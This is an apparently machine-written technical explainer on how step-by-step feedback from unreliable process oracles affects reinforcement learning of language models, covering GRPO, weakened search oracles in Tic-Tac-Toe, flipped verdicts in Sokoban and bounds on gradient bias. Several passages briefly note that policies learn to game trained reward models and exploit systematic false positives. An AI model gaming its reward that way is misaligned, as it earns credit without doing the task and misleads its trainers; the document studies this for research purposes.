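# When step-by-step feedback from an unreliable oracle harms reinforcement learning

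## What is a process oracle, and how does its verdict become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it late in the training of large language models, once the models can write fluent text, to improve them at mathematics, programming, games and other tasks where someone can check the work. The model usually gets a single score after it has finished. A process oracle is anything that scores the steps in between, such as a search program, a puzzle solver, a second model trained for the job or a human expert. When the oracle is right, its feedback has a big advantage over a final score because it shows which step went wrong. But oracles are often wrong, and a model trained on wrong verdicts can end up worse than if nobody had scored its steps.

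### Eight attempts at one puzzle

A language model is given a Sudoku with ten empty cells. It reads the grid as text, writes a digit into one cell, then reads the new grid and repeats until the grid is full. The model being trained is called the policy, and for any grid it assigns a probability to each possible move. Training starts by sampling moves from these probabilities, so two attempts at the same puzzle can differ. When the grid is full, a small program checks it and gives a reward of 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. This is called an outcome reward because it is given once, for the result of the whole attempt.

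Solving a puzzle that the model nearly always fails should change the model more than solving one it nearly always solves. The raw reward doesn't reflect this difference, so the training algorithm uses the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of the model's usual reward on that puzzle. Proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm, needs a second neural network about the size of the model to produce that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and uses the average reward of several attempts at the same question.

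One round of training then has four stages, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, list as sampling, scoring, group normalisation and update. Say the model makes eight attempts at the puzzle and two succeed. The mean reward $m$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $s$ is about 0.43. GRPO gives attempt *i*, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

which comes to +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The update uses these as weights:

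$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\eta$ for the size of the adjustment, $G$ for the number of attempts, $x$ for the puzzle and $y_i$ for the text of attempt *i*. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make this text more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. This is a policy-gradient update, and nothing in it is specific to Sudoku. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

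Outcome rewards can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model by sampling 16 answers per question and scoring them with simple rules that checked the final answer and its format. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek didn't use trained reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to score final answers or steps, because it had seen policies learn to game them in large training runs.

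### The failed attempt with nine good steps

In one of the six failures, the model filled nine of the ten cells correctly but put a 4 in the seventh, which should have held a 9. The outcome reward is 0 and the advantage is −0.58. GRPO applies that advantage to every word of the attempt, so the update makes all ten moves less likely, including the nine correct ones.

This is the credit assignment problem, a name that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to work by Minsky in 1961. Outcome rewards still work given enough attempts, because correct fills also appear in successful attempts, where they earn +1.73, while the misplaced 4 never does. But the number of attempts needed grows quickly with the length of the task.

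In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyze a toy case where each of $T$ steps is independently right with probability $p$, and an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. With perfect feedback on each step, the average learning signal has size $Tp(1-p)$. With an outcome reward it has size $Tp^T(1-p)$, smaller by a factor of $p^{T-1}$. If the model gets 90% of its steps right, the outcome signal is 39% as large as the step signal on a ten-step task and under 2% as large on a forty-step task. At forty steps, about 89% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so every advantage in those groups would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Yuan, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the toy case favors step feedback, because where a task gives credit for partial success, the outcome signal need not become so small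 and the gain from judging steps shrinks to a constant factor.

A process reward scores each step as it happens. On the failed Sudoku, it would be 1 for the first six fills, 0 for the seventh, and 1 for the last three. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formalizes the difference between process and outcome supervision as purely one of information, where process supervision reveals the reward of every step and outcome supervision reveals only the total. Process rewards are called dense, and outcome rewards are called sparse.

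Early evidence favoured dense, step-by-step feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on each type of feedback by using them to choose the best of 500 candidate solutions. The model trained on step feedback chose better solutions at every amount of training data. But the experiment only tested selection among finished answers. Training a policy against a judge can push the policy towards whatever the judge overrates, and best-of-500 selection exerts much less of that pressure.

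### Three games and three oracles

For most tasks, nobody has a program that can check whether an intermediate step is good. Yuan's group at Tsinghua University picked games where such programs exist. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, uses three of these games.

In Tic-Tac-Toe, the oracle is Monte Carlo tree search. The program simulates many continuations of the game from the current board, trying moves more often if they have gone well so far, and estimates how strong each move is. The oracle approves the model's move if it matches the one the search selects. The default is 10,000 simulations per move. Changing this number changes the oracle's quality, since a search with few simulations has little to base its estimates on.

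The Sudoku oracle is simpler. Each puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with 40 blanks and exactly one solution, so the oracle compares the model's digit with the one in that solution.

The Minesweeper board is five by five with five hidden mines, and a revealed cell shows how many of its neighbours are mined. The oracle judges moves by each cell's mine probability. To calculate this, it considers every arrangement of mines that fits the visible board and finds the share with a mine in that cell. In the paper's later version, the oracle approves opening a cell with probability zero or flagging one with probability one. If neither move is available, it approves the least risky guess. An approved move is therefore the best one given the available information, but it can still hit a mine. When the researchers had a program play the oracle's choices, it won 78.6% of its Minesweeper games, compared with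 100% for the Sudoku oracle.

In all three games the verdict becomes a number in the plainest possible way:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the oracle approves action } a_t \text{ in state } s_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Yuan and colleagues ran 128 attempts per update and normalised the rewards at each turn across the attempts that had not yet ended. If the oracle approves 96 of 128 seventh moves, the mean reward is 0.75, so an approved move gets an advantage of +0.58 and a rejected one gets −1.73. With the same approval rate at every turn, the update would weakly reinforce each of the nine correct fills in the failed Sudoku and strongly discourage the 4.

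Their "group" is unusual because the 128 attempts start from different boards, so a seventh move on an easy board is compared with a seventh move on a hard one. This adds noise, but it shouldn't bias the update much, because subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the chosen move doesn't change the average gradient. The later version instead compares four candidate moves from the same position. It also replaces Tic-Tac-Toe with the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and gives a reward of −1 for an illegal move.

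The discount factor, usually written $\gamma$, matters more. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward and the discounted rewards that follow, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. Yuan's group set $\gamma$ to zero, so each step gets credit only for its own reward. The step-by-step variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* instead credits each step with the normalised rewards of that step and all later ones. A single wrong verdict on move seven then changes the credit of moves one to seven, whereas with $\gamma = 0$ it changes only the credit of move seven.

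The result of the game never enters the reward. The researchers argue that it doesn't have to, since the search already looks ahead, the Sudoku solution already encodes the whole grid, and the mine probabilities already account for uncertainty. This argument holds as long as the oracle is reliable. If the search approves a losing move, the model still receives a reward of 1, and when it loses the game three turns later, nothing in the training signal reflects the loss.

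Where no solver exists, developers use other judges. One option is to have the model continue from a position many times, measure how often it succeeds, and reward a step according to how much it changes that success rate. Another is a process reward model (PRM), a neural network trained to score reasoning steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a PRM, which predicts whether a step is right and which a policy can game, from a programmatic check, which tests the step against a stated rule. A human or machine expert can also judge steps. The later version of the Tsinghua paper uses a stronger language model as the expert on tasks where an assistant has to operate software tools. These judges make more mistakes than a Sudoku solver, and their mistakes follow patterns.

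### Ways of being wrong

A step is good if a perfect oracle would approve it. A false positive is a bad step that the actual oracle rewards, such as a Tic-Tac-Toe move that lets the opponent force a win but is approved because the oracle's search was too brief. A false negative is a good step that the actual oracle doesn't reward, such as opening a Minesweeper cell that is certain to be safe and receiving a reward of 0.

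The disagreement rate is the share of the policy's own steps that the oracle in use judges differently from the perfect one. If the model makes 200 Tic-Tac-Toe moves and the search misjudges 30 of them, the rate is 15%. Because the policy chooses the steps, the rate can change during training even if the oracle stays the same.

It is also a blunt measure. Rad and colleagues use a different one, Youden's index or *J*, for checkers of whole answers, and it carries over to steps:

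$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate} = 1 - \text{false-negative rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

The true-positive rate is the share of good steps that the oracle approves, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad steps that it approves. With rewards of 1 and 0, *J* is the difference in average pay between a good step and a bad one. A perfect oracle has *J* = 1. At *J* = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below zero bad steps pay better than good ones. To see why this matters, take a policy that makes 100 Sudoku fills, 90 of them correct, and four made-up oracles:

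| Oracle | Good fills approved (of 90) | Bad fills approved (of 10) | Disagreement rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| Strict: misses a fifth of the good fills | 72 | 0 | 18% | 0.8 |
| Favours bad fills slightly | 63 | 8 | 35% | −0.1 |

The oracle that approves everything is useless, even though it is wrong less often than the strict one. *J* can also mislead, because it averages over all situations. A Tic-Tac-Toe search can have a good *J* overall and still rate the losing move higher in one particular opening.

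*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer was right. A Sudoku oracle that has a 10% chance of flipping each verdict makes random errors, and its error rates stay the same however the policy changes. An error is systematic if it correlates with some feature of the situation or the answer. For example, a Minesweeper oracle that miscounts neighbours along the edge of the board will misjudge only edge cells. The policy can learn to seek out or avoid such a feature, which changes the error rates.

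Gupta and Joshi call systematic false positives exploitable when a policy can trigger them often enough for training to reinforce them. For example, a Minesweeper oracle might approve every flag, whether or not there is a mine under it. A model that flags cells at random would then get full marks each turn without having to work out where the mines are.

### The leash, and what counts as harm

Many training recipes use a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to limit how far the policy drifts. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty subtracts a coefficient times the divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model, usually the model at the start of training. A bad reward then has to outweigh the penalty to move the policy away from the reference. The protection depends on the coefficient and the reference. *DeepSeekMath* uses a coefficient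 of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001 and replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which slows the drift without tying the model to its starting point. Other recipes, such as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), omit the penalty to encourage exploration. Yuan and colleagues omitted it in all their main experiments, so no term in the objective pulled the model back towards its starting point, although their runs were short, at 100 updates with a small learning rate.

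Two comparisons show whether an oracle has done harm. The first is with a model that had the same start but trained only on outcome rewards. If the model with step feedback does worse, the oracle wasn't worth having, even if training still improved the model. The second is with the base model, which is the model before this round of reinforcement learning. In the Tsinghua experiments, this was the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. Falling below the base model is a worse failure, because skipping the training would have been better and cheaper. Researchers can make both comparisons in-domain, on the game the model trained on, and out-of-distribution, on tasks outside the training, such as school mathematics. Yuan's group reported that the model trained with their weakest Tic-Tac-Toe oracle fell below the base model both in-domain and out-of-distribution.

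## What happened when researchers weakened the oracle on purpose?

Yuan and colleagues weakened the oracle, a Tic-Tac-Toe search, by running fewer simulations per move. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on feedback from searches with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 simulations and kept the rest of the training setup the same, including the 100 updates without a KL penalty. Each copy then played against a strong tree-search opponent, both as first player and as second.

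Two perfect players always draw at Tic-Tac-Toe, so the best return a model can expect against a strong opponent is about 0. With the usual scoring of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the base model's return of −0.31 as first player means it lost about 31 more games per hundred than it won.

| Model | Return as first player | Return as second player | Average on seven other benchmarks |
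|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.31 | −0.35 | 60.92 |
| Outcome reward only | −0.18 | −0.21 | 61.21 |
| Oracle with 100 simulations | −0.48 | −0.52 | 58.47 |
| Oracle with 1,000 simulations | −0.13 | −0.15 | 61.86 |
| Oracle with 10,000 simulations | −0.09 | −0.11 | 62.17 |

The model trained with the weakest oracle got worse, while the model trained only on game results improved. The weak-oracle model's net wins fell by 17 per hundred games from the base model's level, whether it moved first or second. Repeated evaluations of these two models varied by 0.04 to 0.07, so the in-domain fall is about three times the measurement noise.

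A search of 1,000 simulations already beat outcome rewards. Increasing it to 10,000 added only 0.04 to the return, which is about the size of the spread. So the oracle stops being harmful somewhere between 100 and 1,000 simulations, but three budgets are too few to tell where, or whether the change is gradual.

Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that an oracle that often assigns misleading credit can teach a model worse strategies than the ones it started with. They also say the result fits their bound on how far oracle error can distort the update, a bound that grows in proportion to the disagreement rate. But they don't report that rate for any of the three searches, so nobody can check the fit. They could have measured it easily, because a program can solve Tic-Tac-Toe completely and compare each of the oracle's verdicts with the right answer.

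Without that rate, we can't easily tell what the model learned from the weak search. It may have learned to copy the search's bad moves. If so, the 100-simulation search should also do badly against the strong opponent, but the results don't include the search playing on its own. If the search scores above −0.48, copying it can't fully explain the result. The return also combines losses from bad play with losses from bad formatting, since the game's instructions make any badly formatted reply an immediate loss.

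### The falls outside the game

The seven other benchmarks have nothing to do with Tic-Tac-Toe. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and MATH-500 and the two AIME sets of competition mathematics. GPQA-Diamond asks graduate-level science questions. BIG-Bench Hard is a mixture of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of academic subjects. The researchers did no further training before these tests. The model with the 100-simulation oracle scored below the base model on all seven:

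| Benchmark | Base model | 100-simulation oracle | Change | Spread between evaluation runs (base, trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.57 | 93.84 | −0.73 | 0.13, 0.31 |
| MATH-500 | 84.40 | 82.10 | −2.30 | 1.83, 1.95 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.00 | 24.67 | −5.33 | 7.20, 6.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.33 | 14.33 | −4.00 | 3.93, 4.17 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.13 | 40.25 | −2.88 | 3.04, 2.87 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 88.39 | 87.21 | −1.18 | one run |
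| MMLU-Pro | 67.61 | 66.92 | −0.69 | one run |

The two AIME sets account for more than half of the fall in the average. Each has only 30 questions, so the fall on AIME 2024 is 1.6 questions, from 9.0 correct answers to 7.4.

Luck in sampling the answers is a poor explanation for the whole pattern of falls, even though the AIME 2024 fall is smaller than the spread of either model and the falls on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond are about the same size as the spreads. The spread describes how much a single evaluation varies, but the scores for these benchmarks are averages over ten evaluations, which vary much less. Dividing each spread by the square root of the number of runs gives a standard error. The AIME 2024 fall is 1.8 standard errors, the falls on AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 are between 2.2 and 2.7, and the small fall on GSM8K is nearly five.

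Luck in training is harder to rule out. The spreads come from repeatedly testing the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed. The seven falls also aren't independent confirmations, because one training run that generally damaged the model would lower all seven scores.

The first version of the paper also reports results on the same seven benchmarks for ten other trained models, which provide an indirect check on whether ordinary variation between training runs caused the drop. Nine of these models cover each combination of three games and three kinds of reward, and the tenth was trained with the 1,000-simulation oracle. Their averages range from 61.16 to 62.59, all above the base model's. The weak-oracle model's average is 2.69 points below the lowest of these. If ordinary variation could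 cause a drop that large, the ten averages should be more spread out. A single unstable run is still possible, and only repeating the training would rule it out.

Three of those ten models also learned from noisy step feedback, in the form of Monte Carlo estimates that each used 100 sampled continuations of the game. The one trained on Sudoku did worse at Sudoku than the model trained with outcome rewards, but it still averaged 61.16 on the other benchmarks, slightly above the base model. So noise in step rewards doesn't always cause a general decline, and something about the weak search's verdicts may have been more harmful than noise.

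The out-of-distribution fall is oddly large, though. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the gain with the strongest oracle (0.22 and 0.24 in the two positions) was larger than the loss with the weakest (0.17 in both). On the seven other benchmarks, which test competition mathematics, the strongest oracle added 1.25 points and the weakest took away 2.45, even though the training run was short and used a low learning rate. This is surprising enough that it should be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

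### The experiment leaves the paper

In the later version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues replaced Tic-Tac-Toe with Sokoban and removed the search budgets and the tests of a weak oracle on other benchmarks. As of May 2026, they warned in their code repository's README that weak or misleading oracles can degrade both in-domain learning and out-of-distribution generalisation. In June, they still reported on their project page that the 100-simulation oracle hurt the model on both. By late August, the description published with one of the trained models, nics-efc's *VPR-Qwen3-4B-Sudoku*, covered the new training method.

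Neither that description nor the abstract of the later version gives a reason for the change. The simplest guess is that the researchers dropped the experiment when they replaced the game. They may also have come to doubt the result. Neither guess has support in those texts, and the abstract still says that the method depends on reliable oracles.

Much more than the game changed:

| | First version | Later version |
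|---|---|---|
| Game with a search-based oracle | Tic-Tac-Toe | Sokoban |
| Moves that the update compares | Moves at the same turn of 128 different games | Four candidate moves from one position |
| Rival method with step feedback | Monte Carlo estimates | VinePPO, which also samples continuations |
| How the researchers weakened the oracle | Fewer simulations | Random flips of its verdicts |
| Tests of a weakened oracle on other tasks | Seven benchmarks | None reported |
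| Sudoku success with a clean oracle | 56.25% | 80.60% |
| Sudoku cells filled correctly | 85.13% | 84.22% |

In the new procedure, as nics-efc describes it for Sudoku, the model proposes four moves in each position and the oracle scores them. The game continues with one of the highest-scoring moves, and the update uses all the eligible moves. The oracle therefore influences both which positions the model sees and what it learns from them.

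The last two rows of the table suggest that the test changed too. If a solved puzzle counts as fully complete, the first version's model filled about 66% of the cells correctly in the puzzles it failed. The later model filled only about 19% correctly in the puzzles it failed, even though it solved far more puzzles. A rule that ends the game soon after a mistake would produce this pattern, though that is an inference from the averages. Whatever the cause, the difference between the two versions' results shouldn't be credited entirely to the training method. The same caution applies to the two experiments with weakened oracles.

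### Flipped verdicts in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player has to push every box in a small warehouse onto a marked square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle can't be solved.

In the later version, Yuan and colleagues corrupted the Sokoban oracle by flipping a share of its verdicts at random:

| Model | Sokoban success |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.2% |
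| Outcome-only GRPO | 12.2% |
| Clean oracle | 28.4% |
| Oracle with 20% of verdicts flipped | 14.6% |
| Oracle with 40% of verdicts flipped | 16.8% |

Training with a clean oracle added 23.2 points to the base model's success rate. Flipping 20% of the oracle's verdicts reduced that gain to 9.4 points, and flipping 40% reduced it to 11.6, so corruption removed half of the gain or a little more. But neither model trained with a corrupted oracle did worse than the base model or the model trained on outcomes alone. This appears to contradict the Tic-Tac-Toe result.

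The margins over outcome-only training are small, however. The model scored 2.2 points higher with 40% of the verdicts flipped than with 20%. There is no good reason why more corruption should help, so the most likely explanation is variation between runs. If that variation can produce a 2.2-point difference, the 20% model's 2.4-point lead over outcome-only GRPO is weak evidence that the corrupted oracle helped. The lead over the base model is much less likely to be the result of such variation.

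The more worrying half of the original finding was that a bad oracle in one game can make a model worse at mathematics and science. The later version neither supports nor undermines this, because the researchers report no test of the corrupted models outside Sokoban.

### Why a shallow search may be worse than a coin

Flipping 40% of the oracle's verdicts may well leave a higher *J*, the difference in average reward between good and bad steps, than stopping its search early. When the researchers flip 20% of verdicts, a good legal move is approved 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so *J* is 0.6. At 40%, the figures are 60% and 40%, and *J* is 0.2. The signal is weaker, but in every position good moves still receive more reward on average than any kind of bad move, so the noise slows learning without teaching the model to prefer bad moves.

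A shallow search can be wrong in the same way every time. This is an inference from how tree search works, since Yuan and colleagues don't analyse their weak oracle's errors. Standard Monte Carlo tree search first judges a move by playing games out at random, and only gradually concentrates on the opponent's best replies. Until then, it overrates moves that work well against careless opponents.

Tic-Tac-Toe has a simple example. Say the opponent, playing X, holds two opposite corners, and the model, playing O, holds the centre:

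| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | · | · |
| · | O | · |
| · | · | X |

O can draw with correct play by taking any edge, but loses by taking either corner. A corner move threatens to complete a diagonal, so X has to block in the last corner. That gives X two threats, and O can stop only one.

Random play gives the opposite ranking. After O's move there are five empty cells, which the players can fill in 120 orders. If O took a corner, the losing move, O wins in 64 of these orders and loses in 44, for an average result of +0.17. If O took an edge, the drawing move, O wins in 60 and loses in 48, for an average of +0.10. The losing move scores higher because a random opponent usually misses the block.

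A long search corrects the error because it keeps returning to X's strongest reply until the corner's estimate falls. A search with 100 simulations may stop too early, since it has six possible moves to examine here, or about 17 simulations for each if it divides them evenly. How often this happens depends on the search's settings. When it does happen, the oracle rewards the model for the corner, which loses, and withholds the reward for the edge, which draws, so *J* is negative in that position. More training makes this worse because the oracle repeats the mistake each time the position comes up.

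The reward rule may add another kind of error. It rewards only the move with the highest estimated value, though several moves are equally good in many Tic-Tac-Toe positions. All nine opening moves lead to a draw between perfect players, but their estimated values will rarely be exactly equal, so the oracle may approve one and reject the other eight. These false negatives needn't hurt if the approved move is sound, because the model can learn to play it and lose nothing. That would explain why the 10,000-simulation oracle works well even if it too rejects good moves. With 100 simulations, the approved move may also change from one search to the next, leaving the model without a stable target.

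A perfect oracle that approves every non-losing move would often disagree with all three searches, including the useful one. To explain why one search did harm and another did not, the missing disagreement rate would therefore have to count good moves the searches rejected separately from bad moves they approved.

The Sokoban experiment has a second protection, separate from the pattern of errors, because the random flips leave the −1 for an illegal move intact. Suppose the four candidates in some position are one good move, two bad ones and an illegal one, with clean rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Even if the verdicts on all three legal moves flip, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and −1. Normalised as in GRPO, the advantages are about −0.30 for the good move, +0.90 for each bad one and −1.51 for the illegal one. The update wrongly favours the bad moves over the good one, but it still discourages the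 illegal move. Some of the model's gain under heavy corruption may therefore come from following the rules better, though the success rates alone don't show how much.

However, if the flipped verdicts in the new procedure also decide which of the four moves the game continues with, the corrupted oracle will sometimes lead the model into positions it can no longer win. The model would then spend part of its training on those positions, which could be one reason flipping a fifth of the verdicts removed more than half of the gain.

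So the two results can both be right. Random errors made a good oracle much less useful, and a shallow search, whose errors probably follow a pattern, made the model worse. But the game, the training procedure and the type of error all differed between the experiments. The comparison would be much clearer if the researchers had flipped verdicts at random in Tic-Tac-Toe or run a shallow search in Sokoban.

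### A language model as the expert

Both of those experiments started with a reliable oracle and weakened it. In the later version, Yuan and colleagues also tested an oracle that was already imperfect, the stronger language model that serves as the expert on software tasks. The tasks come from τ²-bench, in which an assistant helps a simulated customer. On held-out tasks, training with the expert's feedback did better than outcome-only GRPO.

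The results were less encouraging in the Telecom domain, which the training did not include. A task counts only if the model succeeds in all three attempts, so a model with a 40% chance of success on each attempt would score 6.4%. The untrained model scored 7.0%, the model trained with the expert 4.4%, and the model trained only on outcomes 0.0%.

On Telecom, the model trained with the expert's feedback did better than the model trained on outcome rewards alone, but worse than the model before training. The outcome-only model had no process oracle and fell further, which is a strong reason not to count this drop as a second case of an unreliable oracle damaging performance elsewhere. Training on the other domains seems to have hurt Telecom performance even without an oracle, and the expert's feedback may even have limited the loss.

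If the test used the benchmark's standard set of 114 Telecom tasks, 7.0% is eight tasks and 4.4% is five. That difference of three tasks is too small to show that the expert-trained model is worse than the untrained one.

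## How does an oracle's error change the gradient?

Yuan and colleagues bound how far oracle error can distort the update and give a short proof. The bound is loose, but the proof shows why some errors only slow learning while others train the model to make bad moves.

### A ceiling on the bias

Suppose the policy meets a state $s$, such as a Tic-Tac-Toe board, and picks an action $a$. A perfect oracle gives the verdict $V^*(s,a)$, which is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one. The oracle in use gives $\hat V(s,a)$, which is also 1 or 0 but sometimes differs. If $d(s)$ is how often each state comes up, training on a verdict $V$ tries to raise the average

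$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,V(s,a)$$

Only the policy depends on the parameters $\theta$. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient is again an average over the policy's own actions:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The factor after the verdict is the score function, the same gradient term as in the GRPO update.

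Writing this for both oracles and subtracting gives the bias:

$$\hat g - g^* = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V - V^*)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The difference in verdicts is 0 on steps where the two oracles agree, +1 on a false positive and −1 on a false negative. The bias therefore comes only from the steps where they disagree, and the share of those steps is the disagreement rate $\bar\epsilon$.

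An average of arrows can't be longer than the arrows' average length. Let $G$ be the greatest length the score function can have. (The same letter stood for the number of attempts in the GRPO formula.) Each disagreement then adds at most $G$, so

$$\|\hat g - g^*\| \le G\,\bar\epsilon$$

The bias reaches this upper bound if the score function has its maximum norm on every misjudged step and all the errors shift the gradient in the same direction.

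Yuan and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the bias rises linearly with the verifier's error rate. The bias itself can lie anywhere below that bound, so the proof doesn't support the heading they gave this result in the first version of their paper, "Bias scales linearly with verifier error". In the later version they claim only the upper bound, and add that neither the actual bias nor the final performance has to vary linearly with the error rate.

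An upper bound on the bias is reassuring only if it is small compared with the true gradient, which is also bounded. In any state, the score function averages to zero over the policy's actions because their probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting 1 from every verdict therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, but only bad steps now contribute to it. This means the true gradient is at most $G$ times the share of bad steps.

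If the policy gets 90% of its steps right, the true gradient is at most $0.1G$, so an oracle with a 10% disagreement rate could produce a bias as large as the entire gradient. An oracle that approves every step has this effect. It is wrong on only 10% of the steps, but the gradient it produces is zero. As the policy improves, fewer oracle errors are needed to cancel the true gradient.

The proof also leaves out several parts of real training:

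- It fixes how often each state comes up. In a game, the third move decides which boards the policy sees at the fourth, so a wrong verdict also changes later training data. If the objective adds up all the moves of a game, the ceiling may also grow with the game's length.
- It assumes verdicts of 0 and 1. With the later version's −1 for illegal moves, confusing a −1 with a +1 would count double.
- It has no normalisation. When 96 of 128 moves earn a reward, dividing by the standard deviation makes every advantage, including the mistaken ones, about 2.3 times as large.
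- It has no clipping. GRPO and PPO stop pushing a word's probability once it has changed by more than a set ratio, which was 20% in the later version.

The size of $G$ is also a problem. An "action" here is a whole reply from a model with billions of parameters, and the score function sums a contribution from every word. Without a value for $G$, nobody can convert a disagreement rate into expected damage.

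### Random errors shrink the gradient

For random errors there is an exact answer, because the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR) are the same in every situation. The oracle's average verdict on a step is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V \mid V^*] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,V^* = \text{FPR} + J\,V^*$$

Putting this into the gradient gives two terms. The constant FPR multiplies the average score function, which is zero, and what remains is

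$$\hat g = J\,g^*$$

Random errors therefore change the length of the average gradient and can reverse it, but they don't otherwise change its direction. If the oracle flips a share $f$ of its verdicts, $J = 1 - 2f$, so the gradient shrinks to 60% of its error-free length when $f$ is 20%, vanishes at 50% and reverses above that.

Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean reward, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. This factor matters most when the policy is already strong, so random errors slow the last part of learning much more than the first. With 20% flips and a policy that is right 70% of the time, the normalised update shrinks to 57% of the clean one, close to the 60% that *J* gives. With a policy that is right 99% of the time, it shrinks to 15%, because nearly all the variation in rewards comes from the flips.

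### A choice between two actions

A single choice between a good and a bad action shows how the bound and the scaling compare. Let one parameter $z$ set the probability of the good action, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and let $p$ be 0.7. The score function is then $1-p = 0.3$ for the good action and $-p = -0.7$ for the bad one. With a perfect oracle, the gradient is

$$0.7 \times 1 \times 0.3 \;+\; 0.3 \times 0 \times (-0.7) = 0.21$$

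With 20% of verdicts flipped, the good action earns 0.8 on average and the bad one 0.2:

$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \;+\; 0.3 \times 0.2 \times (-0.7) = 0.126$$

| Verdicts flipped | Gradient | Size of the bias | Ceiling from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.14 |
| 40% | 0.042 | 0.168 | 0.28 |
| 60% | −0.042 | 0.252 | 0.42 |

In the example, the bias is always 60% of the upper bound. The bound is calculated as if every error moved the gradient by 0.7, the largest score magnitude, but an error on the good action moves it by only 0.3.

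The bias reaches its ceiling of 0.14 if the oracle is again wrong on 20% of steps but every error is a false positive. The oracle then rewards two thirds of the bad actions, and the gradient falls to 0.07. If every error is a false negative instead, the gradient is 0.15. The policy therefore keeps 33% of the clean signal with only false positives, 71% with only false negatives and 60% with the earlier mix, although the disagreement rate is the same in all three cases.

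These are averages, but a real update comes from a limited sample of actions. The flips weaken the signal without reducing the sampling noise proportionally. In this example, with the average reward subtracted, matching the clean oracle's signal-to-noise ratio takes about 4 times as many samples at 20% flips and about 38 times as many at 40%. A run with a fixed number of updates can therefore end well below the clean result, even though every average update pointed in the right direction.

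### The same error rate with a different ending

If a policy makes each of a task's four independent decisions correctly 95% of the time, it completes the task with probability $0.95^4$, or 81%. Two oracles judge the decisions, and each is wrong on 10% of them.

The first oracle flips each verdict with a 10% chance. Its *J* is 0.8 in every state, so good actions always earn more reward on average than bad ones, and with enough training the policy approaches 100%.

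The other oracle judges every action correctly in 90% of states. In the remaining 10%, it approves every bad action and rejects every good one. With enough training, the policy learns the right action in the first group of states and the wrong one in the second. It then gets each decision right 90% of the time and completes the task with probability $0.9^4$, or 66%, which is 15 points lower than before training.

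The usual summary numbers don't distinguish these oracles, since both have a 10% disagreement rate and an overall *J* of 0.8. But the first oracle has a *J* of 0.8 in every state, while the second has a *J* of 1 in most states and −1 in the rest.

Early results wouldn't separate them either. Under the plain policy gradient, a policy that gives an action 95% probability changes slowly in either direction. At first, the small gains in the many good states outweigh the small losses in the few inverted ones, and the success rate rises from 81% to about 85%. After that, the policy can improve almost no further in the good states but can still get much worse in the inverted ones, so the success rate drops below 81% and continues to fall.

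This illustration gives the policy a separate choice to learn in each state. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so what it learns in the 90% of states where the oracle is right may correct its choices in the other 10%, or the errors may spread. The illustration still shows how an oracle that is right nine times out of ten can make a good policy worse. A shallow search that overrates the same losing moves every time is an oracle of this kind.

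### Does learning reverse at J = 0?

Most tests of this theory use outcome rewards. Their results still apply to step rewards like those Yuan's group used, because with $\gamma = 0$ the oracle's verdict on a move works like the final score of a one-move task.

Rad and colleagues worked out what GRPO does over many updates. They sort a model's possible answers to a problem into right and wrong ones and follow the probability $p$ of a wrong one. Theirs is a mean-field analysis, which means that it replaces the random sample of attempts with its average. In the simplest case, $p$ changes at the rate

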